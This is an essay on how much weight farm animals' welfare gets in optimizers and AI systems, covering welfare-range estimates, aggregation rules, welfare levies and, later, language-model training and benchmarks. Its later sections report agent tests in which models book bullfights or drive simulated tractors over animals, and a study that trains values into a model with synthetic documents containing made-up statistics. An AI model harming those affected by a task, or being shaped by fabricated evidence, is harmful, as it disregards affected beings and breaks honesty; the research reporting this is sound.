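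The barn example makes w look easier to choose than it is, because all four scores share one scale. On a real farm, profit is measured in pounds and welfare might be measured in hours of pain avoided, so w is a price per hour and a weight of 1 has no special meaning. To set that price, someone has to decide how a chicken's feelings compare with a person's, how to combine the welfare of many chickens, and whether it is good or bad for a chicken to exist.

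### Comparing a chicken with a person

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. Under this principle, if a cow and a person are in equal pain and there is only one painkiller, the person's species is no reason to give it to the person. Whether a chicken's worst pain is as bad as a person's is a separate question of fact that the principle doesn't settle.

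Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* tries to answer that question for 11 farmed species. A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at one time. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers searched the literature for more than 100 traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as parental care or the ability to stop a response that no longer brings a reward. They combined the traits in several models, then adjusted the results for how fast each species may experience events and for the probability that it feels anything at all. The table gives some results, with a person's range set at 1.

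| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The median for chickens compares the intensity of feelings at a given moment, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, who lives much longer. Most decisions also concern changes in living conditions rather than whole lives. Rethink Priorities gives an illustration in which caged hens are 50% as badly off as a hen can be, and hens in barns are 25% as badly off. Moving one hen from a cage to a barn for a year then improves her welfare by a quarter of the distance between neutral and the worst possible welfare. For 40,000 hens, that is worth 3,320 years of healthy human life at the median, 20 years at the 5th percentile and 8,690 at the 95th.

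An engineer who had to enter one number could defend almost any value in that range. The method records most traits as either present or absent, although many come in degrees, and nobody knows how much each trait matters. It also treats missing evidence as a reason to lower the estimate, which probably explains some of the low scores for fish. Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders.

*The Animal-Welfare Levy* (Espinosa and Treich, 2024) instead compares species by the number of neurons in the cortex or, in birds, the pallium, a region with similar functions. A chicken has roughly 60 million of these neurons and a person about 16 billion, so a chicken's feelings would count for about 0.004 times as much as a person's, less than one-eightieth of the median above. Rethink Priorities argues that neuron counts are a poor guide on their own.

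Comparisons between farm animals may be safer than comparisons with humans. Rethink Priorities estimates a 70% probability that, if pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are sentient, their welfare ranges differ by no more than a factor of two. The estimate did not cover cows, but if they resemble pigs, it is hard to justify the answers in which the British shoppers valued a point of welfare more than fifty times as highly for a cow as for a chicken.

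Some philosophers reject Singer's principle. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), defends a hierarchy in which the interests of beings with more developed minds count for more, even when the interests are equal. Many people share that intuition, but a ranking by mental capacity seems to put people with severe cognitive disabilities below other people. Ranking by species instead would require a reason why species matters in itself. Rethink Priorities rather quickly dismisses such hierarchies as very hard to defend. Anyone who accepts one can still use the estimates by discounting them further.

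One can also refuse the comparison, on the grounds that there is no fact about how an hour of a hen's hunger compares with an hour of a person's. Some decisions don't require it. A badly run barn can use its spare capacity without making the birds worse off, and we can approve of that without a common scale. Once the barn reaches its limit, every change that helps one side harms the other. An operator who still refuses to compare them has to choose a temperature for the barn, and that choice implicitly gives welfare a weight.

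### Combining the welfare of a flock

The next choice is how to turn thousands of lives into one number. In the invented flocks below, each bird's whole life gets a score, where zero is neither good nor bad for the bird. In the roomy shed, 90% of birds score 4 and the 10% that go lame score −4. In the crowded shed, 15% go lame. Rationing the feed prevents lameness but leaves every bird somewhat hungry, with a score of 2.5.

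| Option | Birds | Average | Worst-off bird | Total | Total if every life is 4 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy shed | 30,000 | 3.2 | −4 | 96,000 | −24,000 |
| Crowded shed | 40,000 | 2.8 | −4 | 112,000 | −48,000 |
| Roomy shed, rationed feed | 30,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75,000 | −45,000 |
| No farm | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Given the same measurements, an optimizer that adds up the scores chooses the crowded shed, because 10,000 extra lives outweigh the extra lameness. One that averages the scores chooses the roomy shed with full feed, and one that uses only the worst-off bird's score chooses to ration the feed.

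Each of these rules can have unwelcome results. Adding up welfare favours a vast number of lives that are barely worth living over a smaller number of very good ones, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Averaging gives a company a reason not to raise happy birds that would be slightly less happy than the rest. Looking only at the worst-off would justify leaving 39,999 birds hungry to save one from lameness. Prioritarianism is a compromise that adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to gains for the badly off.

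Much also depends on where zero lies, as the last column of the table shows. If every life is 4 points worse, each flock has a negative total and the best option is no farm. If there had to be a flock, the same ones as before would still rank best by the average and by the worst-off bird.

### Whether a broiler's life is worth living

Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, asked four groups of people in France under which conditions a broiler chicken's life is worth living. They described seven sets of conditions: four intensive, two free-range, and one in which the chicken lived until it died naturally at age six. Fewer than 5% of students thought life was worth living in any of the three barest intensive systems. Among farm-animal experts, 15.7% thought it was in the third intensive system and 63.2% in the fourth, which added some improvements. Most animal activists thought life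 was worth living only when the chicken lived out its natural life.

The experts know the most about broilers, but many also work directly or indirectly for the industry. Everyone judged a written description, so the answers show what people believe about broilers' lives and only indirectly what those lives are like.

Their paper also shows why the answer matters when choosing w. If people can decide both how well to treat animals and how many to eat, a higher weight on animals always improves treatment, but it reduces the best number to eat only while the animals' lives are not worth living. In one numerical example, the best number per person is 4.3 at a weight of 0.1, falls to 2.7 at 0.37, where the animals' lives become worth living, and then rises to 10.5 at 0.9. Someone who gave animals more weight to shrink the industry could therefore enlarge it, though the animals would be treated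 better.

Weighing animals' interests also requires deciding how much a death counts, apart from any suffering. If only feelings count, a painless death deprives a bird of whatever good life she would have had, but total welfare doesn't change if an equally happy bird replaces her. On this view, a pig that lives for a year counts the same as two pigs that live for six months each. The value given to a death affects the weight at which a company should slaughter its chickens. A tonne of live chicken takes 500 birds of 2 kg or 333 birds of 3 kg. Suppose growing to 3 kg lowers each bird's welfare by 3 points, or about 1,000 points altogether. Raising the larger birds avoids 167 deaths, so it is the better choice only if each death counts for more than 6 points.

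A fast-growing broiler that lived beyond the usual slaughter age would probably become lamer. If the loss from her death is measured by the future she would otherwise have had, then breeding that worsens that future has the odd effect of making the loss appear smaller.

### Economists who count animals directly

Cost-benefit analysis usually counts farm animals' welfare only through people's willingness to pay, because the animals lack standing, as Leitzel and Shaikh point out in *Economic standing of animals*. A few economists now count animals' welfare directly, and a survey by Espinosa and Treich found strong public support for doing so.

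The economic model behind the animal-welfare levy is simple. One person eats n animals, each of which costs c to produce and has a lifetime welfare of v, expressed in money. The total for the person and the animals together is

total welfare = u(n) − cn + nv

where u(n) is what the person gains from eating them. A person who ignores the animals keeps eating until one more is worth only its cost, c. The total is highest when one more is worth c − v. A levy of −v on each animal closes the gap. If a chicken's life is worth −£5 to the chicken, the levy is a £5 tax, and if it is worth £2, the levy is a £2 subsidy.

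Other ways of combining welfare change the levy. Some economists think a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a critical level. If that level is £3, the chicken with a life worth £2 carries a £1 tax instead of a £2 subsidy. If the goal is to raise average welfare, the levy is a tax whenever people are better off than the animals. For a person whose welfare is worth £100 and who eats nine such chickens, the tax is £9.80 a bird.

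Espinosa and Treich also estimated levies for France. The levy can exceed €50 a kilogram for standard chicken and pork, even though weighting animals by neuron count gives chickens a very low weight. Meat from cows in beef herds would instead receive a subsidy. They calculate that a climate tax on beef alone would reduce total welfare, because the added harm to animals would outweigh the environmental benefit.

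Kuruc and McFadden (2023), in *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture*, add farm animals to a standard model of the economy and the climate. They sum the welfare of people and animals over time, giving equal feelings equal weight. They assume that a life becomes worth living at the welfare of a person living on $1.90 a day, and that a farmed animal's life is as bad as that of a person living on $1.00 a day. Under these assumptions, the meat an average American eats costs the world $122,837 a year, of which $47 comes from climate damage. This cost is $325 for a serving of chicken and $56 for a serving of beef with the same protein, mainly because the chicken takes about six times as much animal life to produce.

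The dollar figures are less informative than they look because they depend on who receives the money. The total for one American implies about 3.9 years of animal life, at a little over $30,000 each. A year costs so much because the model calculates how far world income would have to rise to make up for it, with the money spread over everyone, including people who hardly need it. Under the same assumptions, raising one person's income from $1.00 to $1.90 a day for a year would also make up for a year of animal life, and would cost $329. Measured that way, the diet costs about $1,300, nearly a hundred times less, for the same harm to the animals.

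The estimate of how much farming there should be is more useful because it compares the animals' losses with what people gain from meat. Under these assumptions, the industry's best size is 45% below its current one. If the animals' lives are only slightly bad, equivalent to $1.80 a day, the best reduction is 10%. If their lives are good, the best size in the model is larger than the current one. Chicken remains worse than beef unless the weight given to animals' interests is only 1% of the original and climate damage is about $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far above the usual official estimates of $30 to $60.

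Almost everything therefore depends on whether the animals' lives are bad, and Kuruc and McFadden give several reasons to think so. People put down sick pets whose lives seem no worse than a factory-farmed animal's. They also expect a quite different comparison to favor humans, with a year on $1.90 a day being happier than a year as such an animal. They cite the French survey as showing that a large majority in every group, even farmers, thought the lives of intensively reared broilers were not worth living, though most farm-animal experts did not think this of the best of the four intensive systems. They also argue that if these lives were good, a world of factory farms, given enough of them, would be better than a world with people in it, which they find absurd. But the absurdity may come from adding up lives, in which case it is not evidence about how good or bad the animals' lives are.

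### Whether efficiency spares animals

The argument by Berckmans that efficient farms can feed the world with fewer additional animals also depends on these choices. He attributes rising demand to larger populations and higher incomes, without considering what happens when efficiency makes meat cheaper. The number of animals is

animals slaughtered = meat eaten ÷ meat per animal

Getting more meat from each animal reduces the number of animals needed, but a lower price leads people to eat more meat. Saving feed doesn't change the amount of meat per animal. In the hypothetical cases below, each improvement lowers the price of chicken by 3%.

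| Improvement | Extra sales for each 1% off the price | Meat eaten | Birds slaughtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% more meat per bird | 0.6% | +1.8% | −3.0% |
| 5% more meat per bird | 2% | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 5% less feed per kilogram | 0.6% | +1.8% | +1.8% |

Demand for food usually responds weakly to price, so Berckmans may well be right about improvements that make each animal yield more. He is probably wrong about better feed conversion, the main target of systems such as the Danish temperature controller, unless farmers or retailers keep the savings instead of lowering prices. Cheaper chicken can also draw people away from beef, and a serving of chicken requires about six times as much animal life as a serving of beef.

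Even if greater efficiency didn't affect prices, it could do only part of what Berckmans hopes. If demand rises by 65%, keeping the number of chickens constant would require 65% more meat from each one, so a 2.45 kg bird would have to weigh about 4 kg. Preventing every death in the hypothetical fast-growing flock would supply only 4% more meat.

Whether having fewer animals is an improvement depends partly on whether their welfare is above or below zero, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the animal. Preventing a million broiler lives is a large benefit if those lives are bad, but a loss if they are good and welfare adds up across animals. If farms get more meat from each animal by making its life worse, total suffering can rise even as the number of animals falls.

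### Building concern for others into a reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, show how a learning system could include a direct weight. Their software agent earns rewards for its own task and also for leaving the world in a state that is good for others. Until its final step, it receives only α₁ × its own reward. At the final step it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(final state)

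V is a value function, the total reward that someone else can expect from a given state onwards. P(V) is the probability that a particular V is correct, since the agent may not know what others want. γ reduces the value of later rewards. The α's are "caring coefficients". α₂ corresponds to w, and if it is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. The second agent followed a fixed routine, while the first learned what to do. Because both acted at once, the first received a share of the second's reward as they went along.

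| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | First agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key before leaving |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make returning it worthwhile. A tiny direct weight can therefore prevent a great deal of harm when avoiding the harm takes very little sacrifice. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so the total is unchanged.

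Another test shows what can happen when one being's interests get a very high weight. Walking through the second agent's garden left that agent 20 points worse off. The first agent walked round the garden when it gave the second agent's interests a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it spent 50 points on a fence, which also forced a third agent to take a longer route. In a third test, the agent had to leave a doll for others to play with. An agent that maximized the expected benefit to others put the doll near most of them, while one that considered the worst case put it where the furthest agent had the shortest walk. A version that only avoided making anyone worse off left the doll where it was.

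Replacing the other agents with hens would require a value function for a hen. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning one by observation, simulation or asking many people, but they don't provide a way to do it, and people can't report what a hen feels. Push-door tests could supply part of the function, such as the rising value of a nest in the hour before laying, though they can't separate a strong preference from a consistent one. The function would have to cover what happens to a hen as well as what she can achieve, because a caged hen can achieve very little whatever the controller does.

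Scale would also be a problem. The researchers acknowledge that agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to choose coefficients that correct for this. A designer could put the uncertainty about chickens into P(V), for instance by giving equal probability to welfare ranges of 0.002 and 0.8. The expected welfare range is then 0.401, and almost all of it comes from the high estimate. Someone who thinks the low estimate is right would object to that.

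Finally, the method would need the set of others to stay the same. It can compare two futures for the same hens, but a larger flock includes hens that would not otherwise exist, and the formula doesn't determine whether their lives count as a gain. The version that avoids making anyone worse off also needs a starting point, and if that is a crowded shed, the controller gets no credit for improving it.

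### Decisions a controller cannot make

Even with a perfect value function and the right weight w, a controller can choose only among the actions its designers have connected to it. Suppose the company running the invented barn fixes feed efficiency at 7.07 and room at zero, and lets a controller divide the remaining capacity between growth and walking. With w = 1, the controller sets both to 5. The birds still have no room, and the total is 17.1 instead of the 20 the controller could reach with the same weight if it could change everything.

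Stocking density is the most important of these fixed choices for many birds. Lusk (2011), in *Animal welfare economics*, notes that profit gives a producer a reason to stock animals more densely than any individual animal would prefer. In the invented shed, going from 30,000 birds to 40,000 raised profit by £1,600 a batch and added 3,000 birds that walked badly. If the company subtracted an amount for each bird that walked badly, its best choice would change as follows:

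- Below 53p a bird, it would keep 40,000 birds.
- Between 53p and £1.33, it would keep 30,000.
- Above £1.33, every flock would score below zero, and the company would do better not to build the shed.

A temperature controller that gave the birds' interests a weight w of £2 a bird would cool the 40,000 birds as well as the fans allowed, but it couldn't cancel the shed, choose a slower-growing breed or prevent the parent birds' hunger. If the company had applied the same weight when planning its flocks, it would not have built the shed. Putting w in the ventilation software therefore costs a company much less than putting it in its planning spreadsheet.

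One decision-maker cannot always correct another's choice. In the model of the levy, the best outcome can require both a welfare standard to control how well animals live and a levy to control how many there are. With a standard alone, people would eat too many animals if the animals' lives were bad, and too few if their lives were good.

### The objection to weighing at all

Some philosophers reject the whole calculation, however broad its range. Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that animals have a value of their own that does not depend on how much pleasure they experience, and that nobody may use them merely as a means to other people's benefit. On this view, even a large direct weight is a mistake, because a large enough human benefit can still outweigh the animal's interests. In the invented barn, a weight of 1 gives walking and room a score of 5 each. If growth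 and feed efficiency became ten times as profitable, the same weight would give walking and room only 0.7 each, even though the birds' interests had not changed.

A designer could add a large penalty for each animal killed, as Kuruc and McFadden suggest for people who think killing violates a right. But enough profit would still outweigh the penalty, so a constraint represents a right better. A constraint against causing severe pain could still permit some farms, while one against killing animals for food would rule out broiler farming, whatever the shed's settings. Kuruc and McFadden report that Christine Korsgaard, who argues from Kant's ethics, concludes that all animal agriculture is ruled out if animals have moral status.

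Defenders of weighing answer that rights don't remove every trade-off. If a heater can keep only one of two groups of chicks warm, somebody has to compare the chicks' interests even if all of them have rights. Controllers also already set the temperature in sheds full of chickens. A rights theorist could accept a comfort term in such a controller as the lesser wrong while denying that any value of w makes the shed acceptable, much as an opponent of forced labour might still want the workshop heated.

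## Whose interests general-purpose AI systems count

A farmer can ask a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, how to raise a flock more cheaply, and its answer will favour some interests over others. The model's objective has no feed conversion ratio, and no engineer sets a weight w for chickens in it. How much the birds count in the answer depends instead on the text the model learned from, the people who rated its earlier answers, the principles its developer wrote and the instructions of whoever deploys it.

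### Where animals can drop out of training

Developers first train a model to predict text. The model works through an enormous collection of documents and adjusts itself to minimize

loss = −sum over words of log(probability it gave to the word that came next)

This objective rewards good guesses on any subject, so animals affect it only through what people write about them. Suppose nine out of ten sentences that begin "The farmer checked the birds'" continue with "weight" and one with "comfort". The loss is lowest when the model gives "weight" a probability of 0.9, regardless of which matters more to the birds.

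In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), an early study of what models learn from training text, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues found that this text tends to portray animals as lacking minds. They warned that models would reproduce its euphemisms and stereotypes. AI researchers were already working to reduce gender and racial bias, but not bias against animals.

The way people write about animals also affects what models learn from the text. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on animal advocacy that varied in ten features of language. Seven features, including confident assertion, moral vocabulary and emotion words, strengthened the model's preference for reasoning that favours animals, while hedging and concrete sensory description weakened it. If larger models respond in the same way, a careful scientific paper on lameness may influence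 them less than a confident slogan, which would be a problem for anyone who wants models to learn from the best evidence.

After this first stage, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict their choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Except for β, this is the same formula used to infer a hen's goals from her choices, but here a person makes the choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Suppose raters see two recipes for roast chicken, one of which adds a line on how to buy a higher-welfare bird, and 70% prefer the recipe without it. The shorter recipe scores 0.85 higher, so training pushes the model to drop the line, though the raters may simply find it preachy. An effect on chickens changes the score only if raters notice it and care about it, so the birds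 count through people's concern for them, as they do in surveys of willingness to pay.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, suspect that training on text and training on ratings both contribute to models' neglect of farm animals, though they call this speculation. Outsiders can't easily separate the two effects because developers rarely publish the text or the ratings.

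Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. A single sentence in those principles can lead the model to consider an interest that the training text and the raters neglected. This step leaves animals out if no principle mentions them. It can also leave them out in practice if a principle names them but doesn't say how much they count, since the model then has only its earlier training to rely on.

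The last influence comes after training, when a company building a product on a model gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt. A poultry company's prompt will probably be about poultry production.

### Whose values an AI should serve

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Animals would count only to the extent that people care about them. Russell argued that many people do care, and that giving animals more weight would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do, which he found hard to defend. He thought it more defensible to argue that people's short-sighted decisions often harm animals and the environment as well as their own interests,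 and that a machine with more foresight would help people avoid those decisions.

However, people build institutions with higher standards than their own habits. A machine that learned from what shoppers buy would give hens less weight than one that learned from surveys or votes. The more serious objection is that slaveholders could also have used Russell's argument. They could have said that a machine built to satisfy their preferences would protect enslaved people as far as slaveholders cared about them, and that it was odd to ask for more. Russell's proposal avoids this by counting every human, but he then needs a reason to count only humans, and the fact that humans build the machines is not enough.

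In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, as well as moral values. An assistant that did whatever a farmer wanted would be aligned with the farmer but could still harm everyone else. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel looked for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair, such as ones they would choose without knowing their position in society. He didn't want developers to impose the moral theory they think is true on billions of people.

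Any such procedure requires first deciding whose interests should count, a question Gabriel raises. Animals can't accept or reject a principle, so an agreement that is fair among people could still treat hens badly. The philosopher Mark Rowlands has suggested that the choosers should not know their species either. Someone who might turn out to be a broiler chicken would be unlikely to accept today's sheds. But this version assumes that animals have a claim to fair treatment, so people who deny that would no longer see the procedure as neutral.

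Singer and Tse think AI ethics should count animals directly. They argued in the magazine *Noema* that animals cannot help design AI, form a movement or report that a system is harming them, so people have to represent them. They praised the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI development, because it requires AI to permit "the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". They also want AI companies to stay out of factory farming and work on plant-based and cultivated meat instead.

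One objection is that companies won't give up a large, legal market. Singer and Tse answered that factory farming is losing public support, as tobacco and coal have, and that involvement in it could damage a technology company's image. On this answer, animals matter only insofar as their treatment affects the company, and the answer would fail wherever farm contracts stayed profitable. Their moral argument doesn't depend on this answer, because a practice can be legal and still wrong.

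A harder objection is about legitimacy. A company that writes its own view of animals into a model used by hundreds of millions of people makes a contested moral choice on their behalf. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer answered part of this objection in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025). They argued that developers should give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare, because we should prevent harm to animals when doing so has no significant cost. Very few people defend pointless cruelty, so this standard imposes much less on anyone, but it also protects animals much less. In the invented shed, keeping 30,000 birds instead of 40,000 would cost the company £1,600 a batch, more than a quarter of its profit, which the company would certainly consider significant.

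Adrià Moret's earlier proposal is more ambitious. It builds on AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Moret's version, which he calls sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including any future digital minds (Moret, 2023). An AI that followed only human wishes could cause suffering on an enormous scale if better-informed humans still cared little about other beings. Directly including those beings' wishes reduces that risk.

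Defenders of the human version can reply that the change is unnecessary because well-informed people would care about animals. That may be true, but the animals would bear the loss if it were false. A different weakness of Moret's plan is that nobody knows what a hen would want if she knew more. A hen who understood slaughter dates and growers' contracts would not be much like a hen. Push-door tests show what she wants now, and anything beyond that would come from the people doing the extrapolating.

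### What developers and regulators have written

*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the things for its Claude models to weigh. It sets no fixed weights for trading off that welfare against a farmer's profit. It also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The constitution covers the general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. A model built for farm companies could be one of those.

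OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, states its general aims in terms of people. Models should meet the needs of users and developers, OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", and models should not seriously harm "users or others". These aims leave unclear whether "others" includes animals such as chickens. OpenAI's later explanation, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also describes the benefits of AI as benefits to people, in areas such as health, education and work.

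The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to animals at least indirectly, by listing "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk. This makes it one of the first major AI governance documents to name the subject, according to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026). The practical effect may be small. The code is voluntary, and even a developer that follows it closely could learn very little about how its model treats animals. The code doesn't require any particular test, and the four risks it singles out for every signatory to assess are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

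### How models answer questions about animals

*The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024), by Ghose, Tse and colleagues, describes a first attempt to score how much language models consider animals' interests. It rates answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on this and on truthfulness, and presents the result as a proof of concept. AnimalHarmBench, which Kanepajs and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks a model questions about animals, some from Reddit and some synthetic, and uses another model to judge the potential for harm in each answer. A 2026 test called MANTA adds three rounds of scripted pressure to see whether a model stops considering animals' interests when a user pushes back.

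Jotautaitė and colleagues tested whether models label common attitudes towards animals as wrong. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,003 first-person statements, such as a customer's praise for a pigskin jacket, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They labeled statements about using animals for fur wrong more often (49%) than statements about using them for meat (28%), which roughly matches how Western societies treat the two.

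The 86% is hard to interpret because every statement was speciesist by design, so a model that answered "speciesist" every time would have scored 100%. The 34% measures agreement with a moral view that most people don't hold. When a model accepts leather boots, its answer may take the cow's interests into account and reach the usual conclusion, or it may leave them out.

The models appeared less speciesist than people on two tests and more speciesist on a third. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more speciesist attitudes, Americans averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. When a human and a chimpanzee had the same mental abilities and only one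 could have a medicine, the models had no preference, while people favoured the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity more than species. If so, a model that assumes chickens have low mental capacities would give their interests less weight. The questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have learned which answers look good.

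In the clearest result, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They did so neutrally or approvingly 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused or objected 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. The animals' capacities can't easily explain this gap, since pigs are not obviously less sentient than dogs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

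### Agents that act

A model can write thoughtfully about animals and still harm them while carrying out a task. Two tests from 2026 gave models tools and recorded what they did. Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI to care about animals, co-authored both tests. Both score actions by fixed rules, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they still depend on which situations the designers chose.

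The first study made ten models act as travel agents. In one of 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent can book one of seven real options, including a bullfight and a flamenco show. The user never mentions animals. Choosing at random would avoid harmful options 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%.

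Random choice is a harsh baseline for the models, because the designers made the harmful option the best match for the user's request. A competent human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, but nobody has measured how often. The second half of the experiment is more informative. Brazilek and colleagues changed the system prompt so that the agent worked for a company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, though the prompt didn't say which trips to avoid. The models could evidently recognize the harm, but most did not act on it until the operator expressed an interest in the welfare of those affected.

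Scores also varied widely between similar activities. Models avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. They did better where a larger share of public discussion concerned the animals' welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios), while the total amount of such discussion predicted little. This is consistent with models learning from the balance of what people write. If the same holds for food, the many chicken recipes may outweigh a substantial literature on chicken welfare.

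#### Paying to spare an animal

In the second test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each ran two tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm. An autopilot drove and stopped whenever something blocked the route. The model could then drive over the obstacle without penalty, swerve, usually for a penalty of 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture for a larger penalty. Hitting a rock, however, carried a penalty of 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they were taking the penalties into account.

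One version of the prompt told the models that their team would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other version left morality out. Neither said that animals affected the score, and both told the models to act as though the shift were real. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality in the prompt | No mention of morality |
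|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When the prompt included a moral instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 3 animals in 712 encounters and brought in more of its own corn than any other model. Sparing the animals therefore reduced its harvest very little, yet without the instruction it drove over every animal. The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over the animal in 17.8% of encounters with the instruction, but a fault in its run without the instruction ruled out a fair comparison.

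The instruction's effect was also fragile. Removing four leftover points about how to drive from the prompt cut Gemini's rate from 38.7% to about 4%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, so the operating instructions seem to have made the model less likely to follow the moral one. Turning off step-by-step reasoning had an even larger effect, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%. A software company that disabled reasoning to save money could therefore remove most of the protection without noticing.

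Some models drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. An agent that gave animals a limited direct weight would behave this way. But some models also drove over animals when swerving used no fuel, which no positive weight can explain.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models treated farm animals as property, but that reason appears in none of the models' answers, and the difference could also arise because some of the wild species can be seen as pests. If they are right, the farm animals counted because they were useful to their owners, which would not protect a lame broiler who costs more to treat than she is worth.

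Models might not drive over a real pig so readily. The prompt described a game-like grid and stated that flattening things carried no penalty. Some models' reasoning mentioned a game, but this was also true of models that spared animals. When the prompt stated that the treatment of animals affected the score, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 drove over fewer than 1% of them. The two tests also rank models differently. Of the four models in both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel agent test and worst on the tractor test, so neither test is a general measure of how much weight a model gives to animals.

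### Training a model on documents about compassion

System prompts are easy to change, so concern for animals would help them more if it were part of the model itself. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (April 2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh reported an attempt to train this concern into Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used about 2,700 synthetic documents, though their own counts range from 2,500 to 3,000.

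Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents from a template that combined 40 subject areas with forms such as policy memos, news articles and research abstracts. Without telling the reader to care about animals, the documents describe helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants as naturally developing empathy for them, and present attention to welfare as something successful institutions do because it gets better results. Much of the evidence in the documents is made up, since the template called for authoritative writing with realistic statistics. A developer who copied the method would be teaching a model to be kind partly by training it on falsehoods, which is hard to reconcile with wanting it to be honest.

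For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. They scored both copies on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions. One asks for help planning a pesticide spray over 1,200 acres of corn, without mentioning welfare. Another asks whether to remove an invented sea creature from its vent. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful alternatives. The score is the share of passes.

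The researchers then gave both copies ordinary training in following instructions, with no focus on animals, to see what would survive.

| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

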